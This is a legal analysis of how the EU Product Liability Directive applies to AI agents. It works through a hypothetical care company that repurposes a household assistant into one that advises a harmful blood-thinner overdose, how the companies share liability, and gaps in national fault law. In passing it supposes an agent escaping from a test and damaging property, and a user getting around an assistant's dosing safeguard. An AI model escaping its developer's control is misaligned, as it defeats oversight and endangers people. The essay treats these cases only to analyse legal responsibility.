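Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. The directive uses product safety law's test for a substantial modification or, where that law has none, a test close to the Blue Guide's.

The modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. The original manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect probably arose after release, unless it controlled the software, update or substantial modification that caused the defect. The manufacturer also remains liable if it could have supplied an update needed for safety and did not.

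The definition of control causes a problem for agents. A manufacturer has control if it makes or consents to a change, but the definition also mentions its ability to supply updates. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can always update it. On a literal reading, nobody could modify such an agent outside the supplier's control, so the modification rule would not apply to hosted agents.

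The two parts of the definition make more sense if consent decides who is liable for a particular change and the ability to update decides how long the original manufacturer remains liable for its own software. The directive's recitals support this reading. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. A supplier that lets customers connect any tool has therefore not consented to every tool they connect. But if it presents a tool as part of its agent, it is liable for that tool too.

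A business that modifies an agent for its own work can also be liable. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, which is surely right because the adviser has not changed the product. But if a care home rebuilds an assistant to manage its residents' medicines, the rebuilt assistant counts as a new product, and the care home puts it into service by using it in the course of business.

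### A wrong dose

Suppose an agent supplier sells a household assistant for shopping, reminders and calendars. In 2027, a home-care company turns it into a medication assistant. The care company writes instructions on when patients should take their medicines, connects another firm's tool for looking up tablet strengths, and sells the result to private customers through a marketplace. The agent supplier does not know about this. The assistant tells a patient to take far too much of a blood thinner, and she suffers internal bleeding. Her losses are €22,000 in treatment costs, €26,000 in wages and €12,000 for pain and suffering, a total of €60,000.

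The care company has substantially modified the assistant, because a household planner that nobody assessed for use with medicines can now cause an overdose. The patient may also be able to sue other companies.

| Company | Why it may be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Care company | It modified the assistant and sold it | The defect is in a part its changes did not affect |
| Agent supplier | It made the original assistant and built the model into it | The defect arose from changes it did not authorise |
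| Model developer | It made a component, the model | The defect comes from the design of the assistant, not from the model |
| Toolmaker | It made a component, the lookup tool | The defect comes from the way the care company used the tool |
| Marketplace | Only if it appears to be the seller, or to control the seller, and fails to identify a responsible company | It names the care company within a month of the patient's request |

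Under the directive, a component can be any item, tangible or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. This covers an AI model, though the directive does not mention AI models by name. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue whoever imported the model or acts as the developer's authorised representative.

The patient must prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. To prove the defect against the care company, she only has to show that the medication assistant as a whole was unsafe, not which part failed, because a manufacturer is also liable for the components it builds in. To blame the model, the care company has to prove that its changes did not affect the model's part in the accident. That will be difficult, since the company's instructions gave the model a task for which nobody had tested it. The defence is more convincing if the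 model also misreads numbers in unrelated tasks, such as reading shopping lists.

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the care company's instructions, the tool's answers and the logs on the developer's servers. The companies may have to compile the material into a form she can understand. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets, but secrecy does not automatically justify withholding them. The duty applies only to defendants, and national law determines whether anyone else must disclose evidence. If the developer holds the most important logs, the patient has a reason to sue it too, although in many countries she would risk paying its legal costs if she lost.

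Several presumptions also help her. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use.

The breach of a safety requirement may be the easiest to establish. If the care company's assistant checks doses for individual patients, it is probably a medical device under the *Snitem* judgment. If the company never had it assessed as one, the patient can point to that breach. She still has to show that the defect caused her bleeding, but the court presumes this too if the harm is typical of the defect.

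If the case is still too complex to prove, the patient only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. Under the directive's recitals, machine learning can be a source of this complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith finds that Finland and Sweden plan to make it easier to qualify for this lighter burden of proof, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or weaker national rules. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

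### How the companies share the cost

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full €60,000 from any of them. The company that pays can then recover money from the others under national law. The shares below are invented to show how this might work.

| Where the fault lies | Who may owe the patient €60,000 | Possible final shares |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions told the assistant to add missed doses to the next one | Care company | Care company €60,000 |
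| The tool returned the wrong tablet strength | Care company and toolmaker | Toolmaker €42,000, care company €18,000 |
| A new model version drops decimal points in any kind of document | Model developer, agent supplier and perhaps the care company | Developer €45,000, agent supplier €15,000, if the care company proves its defence |

The agent supplier appears in the last row although it did nothing wrong. It built the model into its assistant and is liable for the developer's updates if it authorised them. An agent supplier should therefore make sure its contract with the developer provides for such claims.

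In the toolmaker's case, the patient would probably sue the care company, which she knows. The care company would pay her €60,000 and try to recover €42,000 from the toolmaker. It bears the whole loss if the toolmaker has gone bankrupt, or if the toolmaker was a small company when it released the tool and the care company agreed by contract not to seek repayment. The directive allows such agreements in order to protect small software firms, but they do not stop the patient from suing the toolmaker directly.

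The care company would also have nobody to recover compensation from if the tool were a hobbyist's free open-source program, because the directive does not cover the hobbyist. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that sells only a skill. Information is not a product under the directive, and a skill is partly text. But an agent carries out that text much as a computer runs a program, so a court should treat a commercial skill as software.

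If a hacker exploited a security flaw in the tool to change the dose, the companies responsible for the flaw would still owe the patient full compensation.

### When the family repurposes the agent

The result changes if the patient's son, rather than a care company, types the same instructions into the household assistant at home. He does not supply the assistant in the course of business, so he does not become its manufacturer. The patient would have to show that the assistant was already defective when the supplier sold it.

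She has a reasonable argument. People who use an assistant for reminders will predictably ask it about their medicines, and they may expect it to refuse to calculate a dose or to tell them to check with a pharmacist. If the supplier added such a safeguard and the son worked hard to get around it, her claim is much weaker.

If the court finds the assistant defective, the son's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes his mother. The supplier could seek a contribution from him only if national law allows it. But if she had typed the instructions herself and the court considered her careless, it could reduce her compensation, for example by a quarter, to €45,000.

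### Why the rejected applicant cannot use the directive

Suppose the retailer's office assistant unfairly ranks an applicant near the bottom, and she loses two years' pay at €30,000 a year. She has lost as much as the patient, but she probably gets nothing under the directive, because her lost pay does not result from an injury. If the rejection made her ill and a doctor recognised the illness, she could in theory claim for that, but she would have to show that the assistant was unsafe and caused the illness.

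She has better claims under other laws. Under EU equality law, she can claim against the retailer, and once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that it did not discriminate. She may also get compensation under data protection law. A claim against the assistant's supplier is harder, because the supplier was not her prospective employer and did not know about the hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company supplying screening software acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). That theory fits a vendor of hiring software better than a supplier whose customer repurposed a general assistant.

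### What national fault law has to cover

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for claims like these, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, where the injured person must show that someone acted wrongly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

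The proposal would have made it easier to connect fault to the harm, but the applicant would still have had to prove the fault. National law now governs both fault and its link to the harm, and it differs between countries. It also has to cover purely financial losses, companies' losses, harm from a business's careless use of a sound agent, and accidents before release. If an agent escapes from a test and damages someone's property, its developer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never placed the agent on the market or put it into service.

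The delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules makes it harder for the applicant to show fault. In some countries, people can more easily hold a company liable if it broke a law meant to protect them, but the high-risk duties don't yet apply to the retailer.

Blycha and colleagues reject the defence that a company could not foresee what its agent would do. They argue that the company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, and that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They rely mainly on cases from Australia and other common-law countries, which do not bind most EU courts, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a retailer that lets software rank applicants can foresee unfair rankings without knowing who will be harmed.

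*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for a new EU law to recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring the rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little misleading, because the new directive will cover an agent that burns down a house just as it covers the charger. People like the rejected applicant have a greater need for a new law.

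One option is strict liability for whoever deploys an agent. Blycha and colleagues consider this an open question and warn that companies might stop using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. For hiring, a narrower rule would be enough. It could require the employer and its suppliers to disclose their evidence and explain a suspicious pattern of rankings.

### Can liability make up for missing safety duties?

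Liability gives suppliers a reason to take precautions that the AI Act does not require. The household assistant's supplier has no duty under Article 9 to plan for questions about medicines, but it may owe an injured user €60,000 if it doesn't. Januschewsky argues that product liability matters more than the AI Act for small businesses that build software, and the same is probably true for agents outside the high-risk list. The developer, the supplier and the modifier can also all be liable in one case, even if each thought testing was another company's job.

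But a claim is harder to win when a company repurposes an agent for a use with few specific safety rules. The patient benefits from a presumption of defect because the care company skipped an assessment that medical device law required. Without such a breach to rely on, an injured person must prove the defect in another way.

Compensation also depends on people noticing the harm and deciding it is worth a lawsuit. They have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If an agent causes mild anxiety in thousands of users, perhaps none of them will sue, although groups of consumers can sometimes sue together.

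Finally, the company has to be able to pay. If the care company's instructions caused the overdose and the company is bankrupt, the patient may be entitled to €60,000 but receive nothing. Medical device law requires manufacturers to have financial cover for such claims, but a company that never treated its assistant as a device has probably not arranged any. The Product Liability Directive does not require insurance, but it lets countries set up compensation schemes for people who cannot collect. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of insurance.
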